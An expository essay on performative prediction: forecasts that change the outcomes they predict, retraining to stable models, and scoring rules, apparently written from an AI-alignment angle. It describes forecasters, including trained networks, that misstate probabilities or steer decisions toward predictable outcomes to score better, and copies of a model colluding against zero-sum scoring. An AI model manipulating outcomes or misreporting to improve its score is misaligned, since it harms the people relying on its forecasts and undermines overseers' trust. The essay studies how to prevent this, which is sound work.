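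Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin that stable and optimal models can differ. To apply their example to students, let x be 1 for people who have finished a course before and −1 for people who have not. The model's forecast is ½ + θx, and the true chance of finishing is ½ + μx + εθx, where μ measures how much experience matters and ε measures how much the forecast matters. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, those values are 0.25 and about 0.33. The reaction function for experienced students is then 0.6 + 0.2p, where p is the forecast they receive, and the stable model's forecast for them is 0.75.

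The two values are equal only if ε is zero. The optimal model makes more extreme forecasts because, as the next section shows, such forecasts push the students toward outcomes that are easier to predict.

### Why retraining settles down

Companies frequently retrain their models because the data drift, often without asking whether the model caused the drift. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model under three conditions, each with its own constant.

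The constant ε limits how strongly people react. A distribution map is ε-sensitive if, for any two models θ and θ′,

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

The right-hand side contains the distance between the two sets of parameters. W is the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a pile of sand, W is the least average distance the sand must travel to turn one pile into the other. For the student, the sand sits at only two points, "finishes" and "drops out", which are one unit apart. Raising the forecast by 0.1 moves 2% of the sand from one point to the other, so W is 0.02 and ε is 0.02/0.1 = 0.2. Sensitivity therefore extends the slope of the reaction function to models with many parameters.

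The gradient of the loss sets the direction and size of the change that training makes to the parameters. When either a record or the parameters move by some distance, the gradient changes by at most the constant β times that distance. The constant γ is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upward. When γ is large, the best model has a clearly lower loss than models with similar parameters.

The theorem is that if ε < γ/β, exactly one performatively stable model exists, and repeated retraining converges to it from any starting point. For squared error on a single forecast, β and γ are both 2, so the condition becomes ε < 1. This is the same condition as in the student example, where the forecasts converge if the slope is below 1.

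The proof follows two models through one round of retraining. Suppose that their parameters are a distance d apart.

1. People react to each model, and the two resulting sets of data differ by at most εd.
2. That difference in the data changes the average push on the parameters by at most βεd.
3. Because the loss curves upward at a rate of at least γ, a change of that size can move its lowest point by at most βεd/γ.

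After one round, the two models are therefore at most εβ/γ times as far apart as they were. If this factor is below 1, retraining is a contraction, meaning that each round brings any two models closer together. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that all models converge to a single point. This requires a stronger assumption about how people react than Brouwer's theorem does, but it gives a way to reach the fixed point as well as proving that one exists.

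None of the three conditions can simply be dropped. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which retraining never settles, however weak the reaction. The model is a number θ between −1 and 1, every outcome y equals εθ, where ε is the strength of the reaction, and the loss is βyθ. For a given y, this loss is a straight line in θ, so its lowest point is always at one end of the range. When θ is positive, y is positive and the best response is −1. That makes y negative, so the best response becomes 1, and the model keeps jumping between the two.

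The theorem assumes that each round of retraining has unlimited data. Perdomo and colleagues also prove a version for finite samples, in which the model ends up only close to the stable point. This version requires a number of records that grows exponentially with the number of features, so it offers little practical assurance for a model with hundreds of them. Both versions also assume that the distribution map is constant over time, so deploying the same model twice must produce the same data. That assumption would fail if students heard from an older class that the platform exaggerates.

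Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender to see how retraining behaves in a more complicated case. They started with the records of 18,357 real people from a public credit dataset, selected so that about 45% had defaulted. The lender fitted a logistic regression, a standard model that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. The simulated applicants then adjusted three of their ten features, such as their number of open credit lines, to look less risky. Each adjustment was ε times the model's weight on that feature. The lender retrained, the applicants adjusted again, and so on.

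With a small ε, retraining settled within a few rounds, and with a large ε it never did. Of the values the researchers tried, only 0.01 was below γ/β. They also tried retraining in small steps, which settled for small ε even though none of the values met the condition for that method. Meeting the conditions therefore guarantees that a lender's model will settle, but the model may settle even if they aren't met.

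The simulation provides little evidence about self-fulfilling forecasts. The researchers programmed the applicants' reactions, which changed only the information in their applications. Their repayment outcomes stayed the same as in the original data.

### A stable model can be the worst one

Perdomo and colleagues proved that a stable model and an optimal model are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data. So if people react only weakly, a stable model should be nearly optimal.

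Two of them, with John Miller, later showed how little this bound can be worth. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, constructed a problem in which every record lands at z = εθ and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². Substituting εθ for z gives

PR(θ) = (γ/2 − εβ)θ².

Each round of retraining multiplies θ by εβ/γ, so when ε is below γ/β, θ shrinks toward the stable point at 0, as the theorem guarantees. But when ε is above γ/(2β), the bracket in the formula is negative, so θ = 0 has the highest performative risk of any model. Retraining therefore converges to the worst model when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β.

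Squared error gives the same result. For example, suppose students on the platform react much more strongly than before, with r(p) = 0.125 + 0.75p, and 70% would finish if the platform told them nothing. The platform launches with a naive model and tells every student they are certain to finish, then retrains the model after every class.

| Round | Forecast | Share who finish | Squared error on the previous class | Squared error after release |
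|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.875 | – | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.781 | 0.109 | 0.180 |
| 2 | 0.781 | 0.711 | 0.171 | 0.210 |
| 3 | 0.711 | 0.658 | 0.206 | 0.228 |
| Limit | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Each update lowers the error on the data the analyst already has. For the first class, lowering the forecast from 1 to 0.875 would have cut the error from 0.125 to 0.109. But the next class hears the lower forecast and fewer of its members finish, so the error rises to 0.180. The gap between the forecast and the share who finish shrinks with every update, from 0.125 at launch to zero in the limit. The total error still grows, because the share who finish gets closer to one half, which makes each person's outcome harder to predict.

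At launch, the platform's influence raises completion 17.5 percentage points above what it would be without forecasts. By the end, it lowers completion by 20 points, although a check of the final model would find its forecasts perfectly accurate. The analyst wants only to be accurate, the training rewards only a good fit to past data, and no part of the system searches for a way to discourage students.

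This example requires a slope above 0.5, which is steeper than any in the rating experiments. Slopes that steep are more plausible where forecasts trigger large decisions, such as refusing a loan or ending a treatment, or where people copy each other.

Miller and colleagues recommend minimising the performative risk directly. They prove that this is manageable, because the risk has no misleading local minima, when the distribution map meets an additional condition and ε is no more than γ/(2β). They also propose a faster method for cases where the data's response to the model has a simple form. The developer first estimates that response, then picks the model with the lowest estimated risk.

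This advice is sensible for a lender who wants fewer surprises. But a developer who follows it no longer restricts a human model to prediction-only use, because the developer now chooses forecasts by what they will cause. Plain retraining avoids this choice, but it can still have the effect it had on the students in the table.

### Forecasts that pass every test

The convergence theorem excludes reactions with cut-offs, because a reaction that jumps is not ε-sensitive for any finite ε. Such reactions are common. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives the example of school counsellors who pay extra attention to pupils whose predicted chances fall below a fixed level. It proves that a forecaster can make correct predictions even when people react this way, if "correct" means passing a set of statistical tests.

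A test is a function c(x, p) of a person's features and forecast. A predictor passes if

|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε for every test c in the set,

where ε is now just a small tolerance. Suppose that c is 1 for students under 20 and 0 for everyone else. Passing this test means that, on average, the forecasts for students under 20 are neither too high nor too low. If the only test is the constant 1, the forecasts need to be right on average over everybody, which Perdomo identifies as the standard of the 1954 papers. A larger set of tests is more demanding.

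One algorithm that meets the standard, K29, uses its past errors to choose each forecast. For a new student and a possible forecast p, it adds up its earlier errors (outcome minus forecast), giving more weight to cases with similar features and similar forecasts. A positive total means forecasts near p have been too low for students like her. The algorithm looks for the p at which the total is zero. If the total is still positive at 1, it forecasts 1, and if the total is already negative at 0, it forecasts 0. After n students, the final predictor picks at random one of the n rules the algorithm has used and applies it.

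As with the student's fixed point, the zero exists because a continuous function cannot change sign without passing through zero. But here the continuous function is the forecaster's own tally, which the designer can make as smooth as necessary, so the reaction function can have jumps anywhere.

The guarantee holds even when people react suddenly to forecasts, because it holds against an opponent who sees each forecast and then picks the outcome to make it wrong. A student who reacts to her forecast can be no worse than that opponent. The error on the tests shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of students, so four times as many students halve it. This is about the same rate as when forecasts have no effect. Perdomo's result assumes that forecasts affect only outcomes, so it doesn't cover people who change their features, like the loan applicants who tidied up their records.

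In the example of the counsellor with a single cut-off, the platform could pass by telling three-sevenths of the students 0.499 and the rest 0.500. The first group gets the phone call and finishes with probability 0.9, while the second finishes with probability 0.2. Overall, half of the students finish, in line with the forecasts. Any test that varies smoothly with the forecast treats 0.499 and 0.500 as nearly the same number, so it finds almost no error. A test that separated the two groups would reveal the problem, but K29's guarantee covers only smooth tests. All the students are told that their chances are about even, although a random difference of 0.001 in the forecast determines who gets help.

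In Perdomo's own, starker example, an event happens with probability p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5, and with probability p − 0.01 if it is higher. No single forecast is exactly right. A random mixture of 0.5 and a number very slightly above it passes every smooth test, but it explains none of the variation in outcomes, and its squared error of about 0.25 is essentially the worst performative risk possible here. A forecast of 0 would have made the event almost impossible and a forecast of 1 would have made it almost certain, each with an error of only 0.01. Perdomo also proves that, for yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, predictors that pass a suitable set of tests are performatively stable, so the algorithm reaches the same kind of solution as retraining does.

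Perdomo treats the mixture as a failure, because a better predictor would have steered the event to 0 or 1. But someone worried about manipulation may prefer a predictor that leaves the event open over one that decides it. His example shows that accurate forecasts can be uninformative, but it doesn't settle whether an accurate forecaster ought to steer.

These tests are also a poor way to detect influence. *From Fairness to Infinity* (Dwork, Hays and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard as a comparison between two worlds, one where outcomes come from real life and one where a computer draws them at random according to the forecasts. A predictor passes when no test in the set can distinguish the two. Perdomo points out that someone who looked only at such data might conclude that the predictor was very good and wasn't influencing anything.

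### True after release, but not inert

Self-consistency guarantees only that a forecast is accurate after release, not that its influence is good. At 0.75 the platform's forecast is exactly right, and the student is five percentage points more likely to finish than if it had told her nothing. That influence is welcome, but a forecast that ruined Merton's sound bank by predicting its failure would also be self-consistent.

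A fixed point leaves people unaffected only if it equals the probability they would have had without a forecast. That can happen when a forecast tells people nothing new, as in the experiment where the recommender's unaltered predictions had no detectable effect on average ratings. But this student's chance of finishing stays at 0.70 only if the platform tells her 0.50, because r(0.50) = 0.70, and that forecast understates her chance by 20 points. The platform can give her an accurate forecast, but doing so would change her chance of finishing.

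A self-consistent forecast can also lead to a bad outcome. Suppose the student who gives up when her odds look worse than even has a 70% chance of finishing if the platform shows her no forecast. A forecast of 0.2 would lower that chance to 20%, and a forecast of 0.9 would raise it to 90%, so either forecast would come true.

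## What scoring for accuracy rewards when the forecast changes the outcome

Suppose the course platform hires a forecaster, human or machine, who knows the student's reaction function, wants the best possible Brier score, and doesn't care whether she finishes. The platform uses a proper scoring rule to reward honesty. The honest forecast is 0.75, the only one that stays true after release, but it does not get the best expected score.

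### Why exaggeration pays

The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is a penalty for inaccuracy plus a penalty for uncertainty about whether the student will finish:

(p − r(p))² + r(p)(1 − r(p)).

The platform's forecaster can change both, and with r(p) = 0.6 + 0.2p they add up to

0.6 − p + 0.6p²,

which is lowest at p = 1/1.2, or about 0.833.

| Forecast | Chance she finishes | Penalty for inaccuracy | Penalty for uncertainty | Expected Brier score |
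|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.0400 | 0.2100 | 0.2500 |
| 0.750 | 0.750 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.0044 | 0.1789 | 0.1833 |
| 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.0400 | 0.1600 | 0.2000 |

A forecast of 0.833 is almost seven percentage points too high, which worsens its score by 0.0044. But it also makes her more likely to finish, so the outcome is easier to predict, and that improves the score by 0.0086. The forecast of 0.50, which would leave her chance of finishing the same as with no forecast, gets the worst score in the table.

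Some exaggeration improves the expected score because squared error grows very slowly at first. Raising the forecast from 0.75 to 0.76 adds 0.00006 to the penalty for inaccuracy and subtracts 0.0010 from the penalty for uncertainty. The forecaster gains by exaggerating more until the forecast reaches 0.833, where the next increase would add as much as it subtracts.

If good news instead makes the student relax, the forecaster gains by understating her chances. Suppose r(p) = 0.9 − 0.2p. The honest forecast is still 0.75, but the best-scoring one is about 0.714, which raises her chance of finishing to 0.757. An auditor who looked only for overconfident forecasts would miss this case. In both cases the forecaster misstates the student's chances in whichever direction makes the outcome more certain.

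### Choosing among forecasts that come true

The same incentive affects a forecaster who never misstates anything. The student who gives up when her odds look worse than even has two self-consistent forecasts, 0.2 and 0.9. An accurate forecast incurs only the uncertainty penalty p(1 − p), which is 0.16 at 0.2 and 0.09 at 0.9. The forecaster therefore tells her 0.9, and she will probably finish.

This is lucky for the student, because the score doesn't depend on whether finishing is good. If the two self-consistent forecasts were 0.1 and 0.8, the penalties would be 0.09 and 0.16, so the forecaster would tell her 0.1. Her chance of finishing would then be 10%, instead of 70% with no forecast, and the forecaster would still do well on every check of its accuracy.

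Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts the probability p that a bank will suffer a run. Readers react according to

r(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

so forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would all come true. The Brier score treats 0.1 and 0.9 as equally good, with an expected score of 0.09 each, although one leaves the bank fairly safe and the other probably ruins it. A forecast of 1 does better than either. It makes a run about 95% likely and has an expected score of 0.054, the best available. The newspaper's best-scoring forecast is therefore that the bank is certain to face a run.

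Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that a self-consistent forecast between two other self-consistent forecasts, as 0.6 is here, never scores best of the three under any strictly proper scoring rule. A rule is strictly proper if the honest forecast is the only best one when forecasts have no effect.

### Why a different proper scoring rule doesn't help

The Brier score is only one proper scoring rule, and another might seem likely to avoid the problem. A standard result by Gneiting and Raftery (2007) shows why none does. From here on, let higher scores be better. Let G(q) be the score that an honest forecaster expects when the true probability is q. Under any proper rule, a forecaster who says p when the truth is q expects

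S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p),

where g(p) is the slope of G at p.

On a graph of G, choosing a forecast means choosing a tangent line, and the expected score is the height of that line at the true probability. If G curves upward like a bowl, every tangent lies below the curve except where it touches. Reporting the true probability therefore gives an expected score equal to the height of the curve at that point, and any other forecast gives a lower one.

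To remove the incentive to steer towards certain outcomes, G would have to be flat, so that an honest forecaster expected the same score whatever the true probability was. But then every tangent would be the same line, and misreporting would not lower the expected score. The curvature that makes misreporting lower the expected score also makes an honest forecaster's expected score higher at some true probabilities than at others. This is harmless while the true probability is fixed, but a forecaster who can change it has a reason to do so.

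Oesterheld and colleagues first show that, for any strictly proper rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is a reaction under which that probability is the only self-consistent forecast but another forecast scores higher. The proof starts from a world in which the outcome's probability always equals the forecast. Some other forecast must score higher than the chosen one in that world, because G, the expected score of a forecast that matches the outcome's probability, is strictly convex. They then weaken the reaction very slightly, so that only the chosen forecast is still self-consistent. Scores also change only slightly, so the other forecast still scores higher.

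For instance, suppose that publishing a forecast p makes the event's true probability r(p) = 0.06 + 0.9p. The only fixed point is 0.6, so that is the honest forecast, and its expected Brier score is 0.24 (lower is better). A forecast of 1 raises the true probability to 0.96 and has an expected score of 0.04. It would look nearly accurate because it is only four percentage points off, but it has raised the probability 36 points above what the honest forecast would have produced.

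A second theorem shows that such cases are typical. If a smooth reaction function is drawn at random from a sufficiently spread-out distribution, the probability that the best-scoring forecast is self-consistent is zero, leaving aside forecasts of exactly 0 or 1. A self-consistent forecast can score best only if the slope of the reaction function is zero at the fixed point or the fixed point lies at the bottom of the bowl, which is ½ for the Brier score, and a random smooth function almost never meets either condition.

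The theorem depends on that assumption about randomness. Many real forecasts have no effect on the outcome, such as forecasts of rain or those in messages that students delete unread, and the assumed distribution gives these cases no weight. It also excludes reactions that jump at a cut-off. The theorem doesn't establish how large the misstatement is, and an error of a thousandth of a point would rarely matter.

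### How wrong the best-scoring forecast can be

For the Brier score and a smooth reaction, the best-scoring forecast, unless it is 0 or 1, satisfies

p − r(p) = s(p − ½),

where s is the slope of the reaction at p. For the student this is 0.2 × 0.333 = 0.067, as in the table. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version for any number of outcomes and many scoring rules. It limits the error to the steepest slope of the reaction multiplied by a factor that depends on the scoring rule.

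Under the Brier score, the error is at most half the slope, because p is always within ½ of ½. If s is below 1, the distance from the fixed point is at most 1/(1 − s) times the limit on the error. If people reacted to probabilities as they did to predicted ratings, with slopes of 0.08 to 0.35, the largest possible errors would be between 4 and 17.5 percentage points. For slopes up to 0.5, these limits can't be tightened, because some straight-line reactions reach them exactly.

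When a straight-line reaction has a slope above 0.5, the best-scoring forecast is always 0 or 1. In the strongly reacting class from the last section, where r(p) = 0.125 + 0.75p, retraining led the platform to a forecast of 0.5, which has the worst possible score, 0.25. A forecaster who optimised the score directly would tell the class either that everyone will finish or that nobody will. Both forecasts have an expected score of 0.125, but 87.5% of the students finish after the first and 12.5% after the second.

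The logarithmic score, which rewards a forecaster with the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, limits the error better than the Brier score does. Developers train large language models to minimize the negative of this score. Under the log score, the forecaster's error is at most a little over a fifth of the slope, compared with half under the Brier score. The student's forecaster would give her a probability of about 0.806, which is 4.5 points too high instead of 6.7. The error is smaller because the log score penalizes confident mistakes severely, and a forecaster who says 1 and is wrong loses an infinite amount.

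Oesterheld and colleagues studied cases with more than two outcomes by randomly generating 1,000 ways a forecast could change the probabilities of five outcomes. Their program found the best-scoring forecast under the Brier score within the time limit for 948 of them. The average distance between that forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, and in a quarter of the runs it was above 0.138. However, because the effects were random, forecasting an outcome might make a quite different one likely. Few real audiences react like that, so the simulation shows that large errors are possible but gives little idea of how common they are.

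### Scoring rules designed to keep the error small

For yes-or-no questions, a designer can make the error as small as desired. Oesterheld and colleagues use a scoring rule for which G grows exponentially, with g(p) = e^(Kp) for some large K. The error of the best-scoring forecast is then s/K. With K = 20, the student's forecast would be 0.7625 and she would finish with probability 0.7525, an error of one percentage point.

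But this rule makes accuracy matter much more for some probabilities than for others. It penalizes a small misstatement about nine million times as heavily when the true probability is 0.9 as when it is 0.1. Training on it would barely reward a model for distinguishing a 10% chance from a 12% chance. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule that keeps the error this small must have penalties that vary exponentially, so the problem isn't specific to the exponential formula.

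The exponential rule also leaves the forecaster with an incentive to influence the outcome. Its G rises all the way from 0 to 1, so the highest of several self-consistent forecasts always scores best. That would suit the student, who would hear 0.9 and not 0.2, or 0.8 and not 0.1. It would suit the bank's depositors only if the designer had reversed the formula so that the lowest forecast scored best. The forecasts would be almost exactly accurate, but the designer would in effect be choosing which outcome to reward the forecaster for bringing about.

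With three or more outcomes, any given limit on how strongly people react to a forecast leaves some error that no proper scoring rule can rule out. When reactions are weak, this error shrinks only in proportion to their strength. With two outcomes, a rule can penalize every error heavily because a forecast can only be too high or too low, but with three, a forecaster can shift probability between outcomes in a direction that barely changes the score by itself, while people's reaction to the shift changes the actual probabilities in a way that raises it.

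### When the forecaster takes the outcome as given

These results all concern a forecaster who compares forecasts by the outcomes each would produce. Scoring again rewards honesty if the forecaster instead treats the outcome as given, like the analyst in the last section who only corrected each term's error. Under any strictly proper rule, such a forecaster has nothing left to correct only when the forecast is self-consistent.

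Oesterheld and colleagues model the difference as a game between two players. The forecaster chooses a forecast to match the other player's belief about the outcome, and the other player chooses a belief to match what the forecast will cause. If they choose at the same time, the only stable results are self-consistent forecasts. If the forecaster moves first and anticipates the reply, the exaggeration returns, even though the score is the same.

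Regret-based learning and prediction markets both come close to simultaneous choice. A learning program's regret is how much better it could have scored on the outcomes that happened. Its average regret approaches zero over time if and only if its average prediction error does. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event occurs, and the price ends up close to a fixed point if every trader is small. A trader who owns many contracts profits when the event happens, so they might overpay slightly for more if a higher price made the event more likely. A small trader can't move the price enough for this to be worthwhile.

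The forecast can still influence the outcome under either arrangement. Chance can still determine which of several self-consistent forecasts the student hears, but nobody gets a better score from the choice. The next section examines whether real training produces a forecaster who takes outcomes as given.

### Asking for a forecast of each possible response

When a forecast affects an outcome only because one decision-maker acts on it, it seems natural to ask for a separate forecast for each action the decision-maker might take. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) illustrates this with an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to any patient whose forecast chance of dying is over 70%. Patients of a certain type have a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a 20% chance with it.

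No forecast can be right for these patients. The best-scoring one is exactly 70%, which is as close as the forecaster can get to the 90% death rate without triggering the care. Its expected Brier score is 0.13 (lower is better), while a forecast just above 70% would trigger the care and score about 0.41. If the forecaster gives the best-scoring forecast, these patients don't get the care and nine in ten of them die.

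Scoring conditional forecasts for accuracy can still reward a false forecast. Suppose the forecaster gives two numbers, the chance of death with extra care and the chance without it, and the hospital picks the better option. Each forecast already assumes a particular response, so releasing it should not change whether it is true. But the hospital can score only the forecast for the option it picks, because nobody observes what would have happened otherwise. If the forecaster is honest, the hospital provides the care, and the expected score is 0.16. If the forecaster falsely claims that the care would raise the risk above 90%, the hospital withholds it and cannot test the claim, and the expected score improves to 0.09.

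Othman and Sandholm first analysed this problem in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). In their example, which Hudson retells, a decision-maker who wants to succeed chooses between plan X, which succeeds with probability 0.5, and plan Y, which succeeds with probability 0.25. The forecaster earns the log score, where higher is better, on the forecast for the chosen plan.

If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker chooses plan X, and the expected score is

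0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 = −0.693.

If the forecaster says that plan X has only a 0.2 chance but is honest about plan Y, the decision-maker chooses plan Y, and the expected score is

0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.562.

The lie improves the forecaster's score and halves the decision-maker's chance of success. Plan Y is worse but more predictable, because it usually fails.

Othman and Sandholm proved that the problem extends beyond the log score to every symmetric scoring rule, meaning any rule whose scores stay the same when the names of the outcomes are swapped. If a decision-maker relies on a single forecaster and always takes the action with the best forecast, no symmetric rule can guarantee that this is the action they would most prefer if they knew the truth. A symmetric rule rewards the forecaster as much for a predictable failure as for an equally predictable success, but the decision-maker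 wants only the success.

There are ways around the theorem, but each has a drawback. One is to give the forecaster a share of the resulting benefit. This aligns the forecaster's interests with the decision-maker's, but it requires the decision-maker to put a value on every outcome. AI developers are trying to avoid this because nobody knows how to write down human values in full. Another, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2011, is to choose at random among all the actions, giving even the bad ones a small probability, and to give the score more weight when an unlikely action is chosen. The forecaster then does best by forecasting honestly for every action. But Hudson objects that few people would commit to sometimes taking a terrible action. A hospital, for example, would have to withhold care at random from patients it expected to die without it.

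### Making two forecasters compete

Hudson's answer is to use at least two forecasters and score them against each other. Hudson (2024), in the preprint of *Joint Scoring Rules*, and the later conference paper both give each forecaster an ordinary proper score minus the average score of the others. With two forecasters, call them Ana and Ben, Ana's score is

S(Ana) = s(Ana's forecast) − s(Ben's forecast),

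and Ben's is the reverse. Here s is a symmetric proper score, such as the log score, on the action taken. If a plan is easy to predict, it raises both forecasters' ordinary scores by the same amount, and the subtraction cancels the gain. Neither of them has a reason to prefer predictable plans.

This alone doesn't make the decision-maker choose well, because Ana and Ben could both tell the same lie and score zero. Hudson therefore adds a rule that the decision-maker believes the more favourable of the two forecasts for each plan, then picks the plan that looks best. The proof that this works uses an equilibrium, a set of forecasts in which neither forecaster would gain by changing only their own. Either of them can guarantee a score of zero by copying the other, so both must expect zero in any equilibrium. A set of forecasts therefore can't be an equilibrium if either forecaster could expect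 to score above zero.

Suppose Ana and Ben both claim that plan X has a 0.2 chance of success. The decision-maker picks plan Y, and both score zero. But Ben could switch to the honest forecast of 0.5. The decision-maker would believe him, because his forecast is more favourable, and would pick plan X. Ben would then outscore Ana by 0.22 on average.

Now suppose Ana overstates plan Y, giving it a 0.51 chance, and the decision-maker picks it. Ben can give the honest figure of 0.25 without changing that choice, because the decision-maker still believes Ana. Ben then outscores her by 0.14. In both cases someone gains by telling the truth, so in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the best action and both forecasts for that action are honest. In the intensive-care unit, the patients would get the extra care.

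The forecasts for actions not taken are less reliable. No outcome tests them, so honesty about them neither raises nor lowers a forecaster's score. Hudson points out that a very large lie is still risky, since the other forecaster could persuade the decision-maker to take the action it concerns and win. The decision-maker can also strengthen the incentive for honesty by occasionally choosing at random among acceptable actions, leaving out the terrible ones. A stricter rule that always picks an action on which the forecasters disagree gives them an incentive to be honest about every action, but then even slight random noise in the forecasts can make the decision-maker's choice arbitrary.

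Hudson also proves that any symmetric scoring rule that achieves this kind of honesty must be zero-sum. Ordinary competition therefore doesn't provide this protection, because two forecasting firms that each earn more when their own errors are small would both profit if their clients chose predictable plans. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident, so a developer has to build them in. The theorem doesn't rule out asymmetric rules, including payment according to results, for anyone who can say how good each outcome is.

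### A test with eight actions and eight outcomes

Hudson tested zero-sum scoring in a small simulated world. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities of eight outcomes for each of eight actions, depending on eight background variables. A simulated decision-maker with random preferences tended to choose the actions whose forecast outcomes it preferred. Hudson trained other networks to forecast the outcomes under the log score, and the training took account of how each forecast changed the decision. Few developers would do this on purpose, but it made it as easy as possible for the networks to learn to influence the decision.

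With ordinary scoring, the forecasts became very accurate for whichever action the decision-maker took, but accuracy averaged over all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply. The networks had learned to misdescribe actions whose results were hard to predict, so that the decision-maker avoided them. The worse the forecast for an action became, the more the network's score gained from preventing that action, which left the forecast uncorrected. The benefit to the decision-maker levelled off early. With zero-sum scoring, both accuracy and benefit kept rising.

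In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to steer the decision and compared ways of removing this behavior. One method stopped the training from taking account of a forecast's effect on the decision. Zero-sum training against an identical copy of the network worked about as well, since the two methods adjust the network in nearly the same way. Zero-sum training between two slightly different forecasts worked best, removing more of the steering and doing so faster. Hudson produced the two forecasts by randomly switching off parts of one network.

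This is encouraging, but it supports a narrower claim than the theorem. When the two forecasters were identical, competition did no better than ignoring the forecast's effects. The extra benefit came from small random disagreements between them, and the reason is uncertain. Hudson suggested in the preprint that the disagreements led the decision-maker to try more actions, but in the published version that they give the more accurate forecaster a reason to get an action chosen. The results held up when Hudson changed the scoring rule, averaged the forecasts or used more than two forecasters. But every version used the same kind of artificial world, with no people in it.

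### What the competition takes for granted

The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. If one knows more than another, she again has an incentive to steer the decision, this time toward a plan her rival knows less about. Suppose plan X still has a 0.5 chance, and both forecasters know it. Plan Y now has a 0.3 chance, which Ana knows, but Ben believes it is 0.05 and says so. If Ana is truthful, the decision-maker picks plan X, and she scores zero. If she says that plan Y has a 0.51 chance, the decision-maker picks it, and she beats Ben by 0.23 on average because his forecast is further off than hers.

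Hudson acknowledges this gap and notes that the slightly different forecasts in the experiment didn't lead to dishonesty. But those differences were random and came from a single network. If a hospital set two companies' models against each other, their forecasts would differ persistently, for instance because one company had better data on a certain drug. Using two copies of the same model avoids this problem but makes the next assumption harder to meet.

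That assumption is that the forecasters don't collude. Since their scores always add up to zero, colluding can neither raise nor lower their combined score. If Ana and Ben both understate plan X, each still scores zero, and their only incentive to break the agreement is the 0.22 that one could gain by defecting. Two copies of one model might both keep the agreement if they reason alike and each predicts that the other will do the same. They would also need a reason to prefer plan Y, which the score doesn't provide.

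Cooperation among some of the forecasters can also help, though it is harmful when it includes all of them. If the decision-maker averages three or more forecasts, one honest forecaster may be unable to shift the average enough to expose a lie. Hudson proves in a preprint that the decision-maker still chooses the best action if groups of forecasters can coordinate, because the others can then shift the average together to counter the liar.

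The argument also requires forecasters to care only about their scores. If Ana wanted plan Y for her own reasons, and getting it was worth more to her than 0.14 points, she would overstate its prospects and accept the loss. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules for experts with a stake in the decision, such as employees whose forecasts affect which project their company funds. Such a rule has to outweigh the expert's private interest, which is difficult if nobody knows what that interest is. Designing one for an AI system would require knowing what the system had learned to want besides a good score.

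Finally, the decision-maker needs a complete list of responses. In Hudson's example, a diner asks for a forecast of each restaurant but not of each dish. The forecaster can still influence what the diner orders, perhaps by predicting a disappointing meal so that the diner picks something cheap. More detailed options leave less room for this. Long lists are manageable because the decision-maker can find the best of a thousand options in about ten comparisons by repeatedly splitting the list in half. But someone still has to think of the options, and a response that nobody listed gets no forecast.

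A list of the decision-maker's actions also leaves out the reactions of everyone else who hears the forecast. Suppose the platform asks how likely the student is to finish if a counsellor phones her and if nobody does, and she sees both numbers. Her reaction to them can affect whether she finishes, independently of the platform's decision. Zero-sum scoring would still remove Ana's and Ben's incentive to make the outcome more predictable, because any gain in their scores would cancel out. But the forecasts would again have to allow for their own effect on her, as the single forecast did. When millions of voters read an election forecast, no list of one decision-maker's options covers the reactions that matter.

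## How training a model only to predict can select for influence

The forecaster in the last section compared forecasts by the outcomes each would produce. Few developers would build one on purpose, so the question is whether ordinary training could produce one by accident. Most predictive models are trained by adjusting their parameters to reduce error on past cases with known outcomes.

### Why ordinary training does not reward influence

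Suppose the platform trains a model on students who took the course before it sent out any forecasts. For each student, the training program computes the squared error (p − y)² and its gradient, 2(p − y), which is the rate at which the error changes as p rises. The program then adjusts the parameters to move p in whichever direction lowers the error. The outcome y is already recorded and no forecast can change it, so training can lower the error only by improving the predictions.

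The same is true when a language model learns to predict the next word of existing documents. The author has already written that word, so the model's guess can't change it. Even if a model could manipulate people expertly, doing so would not lower its error on old records, so training would not reinforce the manipulation.

Much of the argument still holds if the platform continues training on students who have seen their forecasts. If the program treats each outcome as a given number, the average gradient is 2(p − r(p)), which is zero at the self-consistent forecast of 0.75. The expected score actually changes at the rate

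2(p − r(p)) + s(1 − 2p),

where s is the slope of the reaction, 0.2 for this student. The second term is there because raising the forecast also raises her chance of finishing. At 0.75 it equals −0.1, so a higher forecast would improve the score, but the program never computes that term. Training therefore stops at 0.75 and does not continue to the best-scoring forecast of 0.833.

So it can seem that developers only need to be careful about credit assignment, meaning which results training credits to which outputs. Under the strictest policy, nobody reads a forecast that will be used for training until its outcome is known. The forecast then can't have affected the outcome, so training can't reward influence. One objection is that a very capable model could work out, without ever seeing an example, that forecasts can fulfil themselves. But knowing that influence is possible doesn't give a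 model a reason to use it, so the objection is incomplete without an explanation of why a model would do something that training never rewarded.

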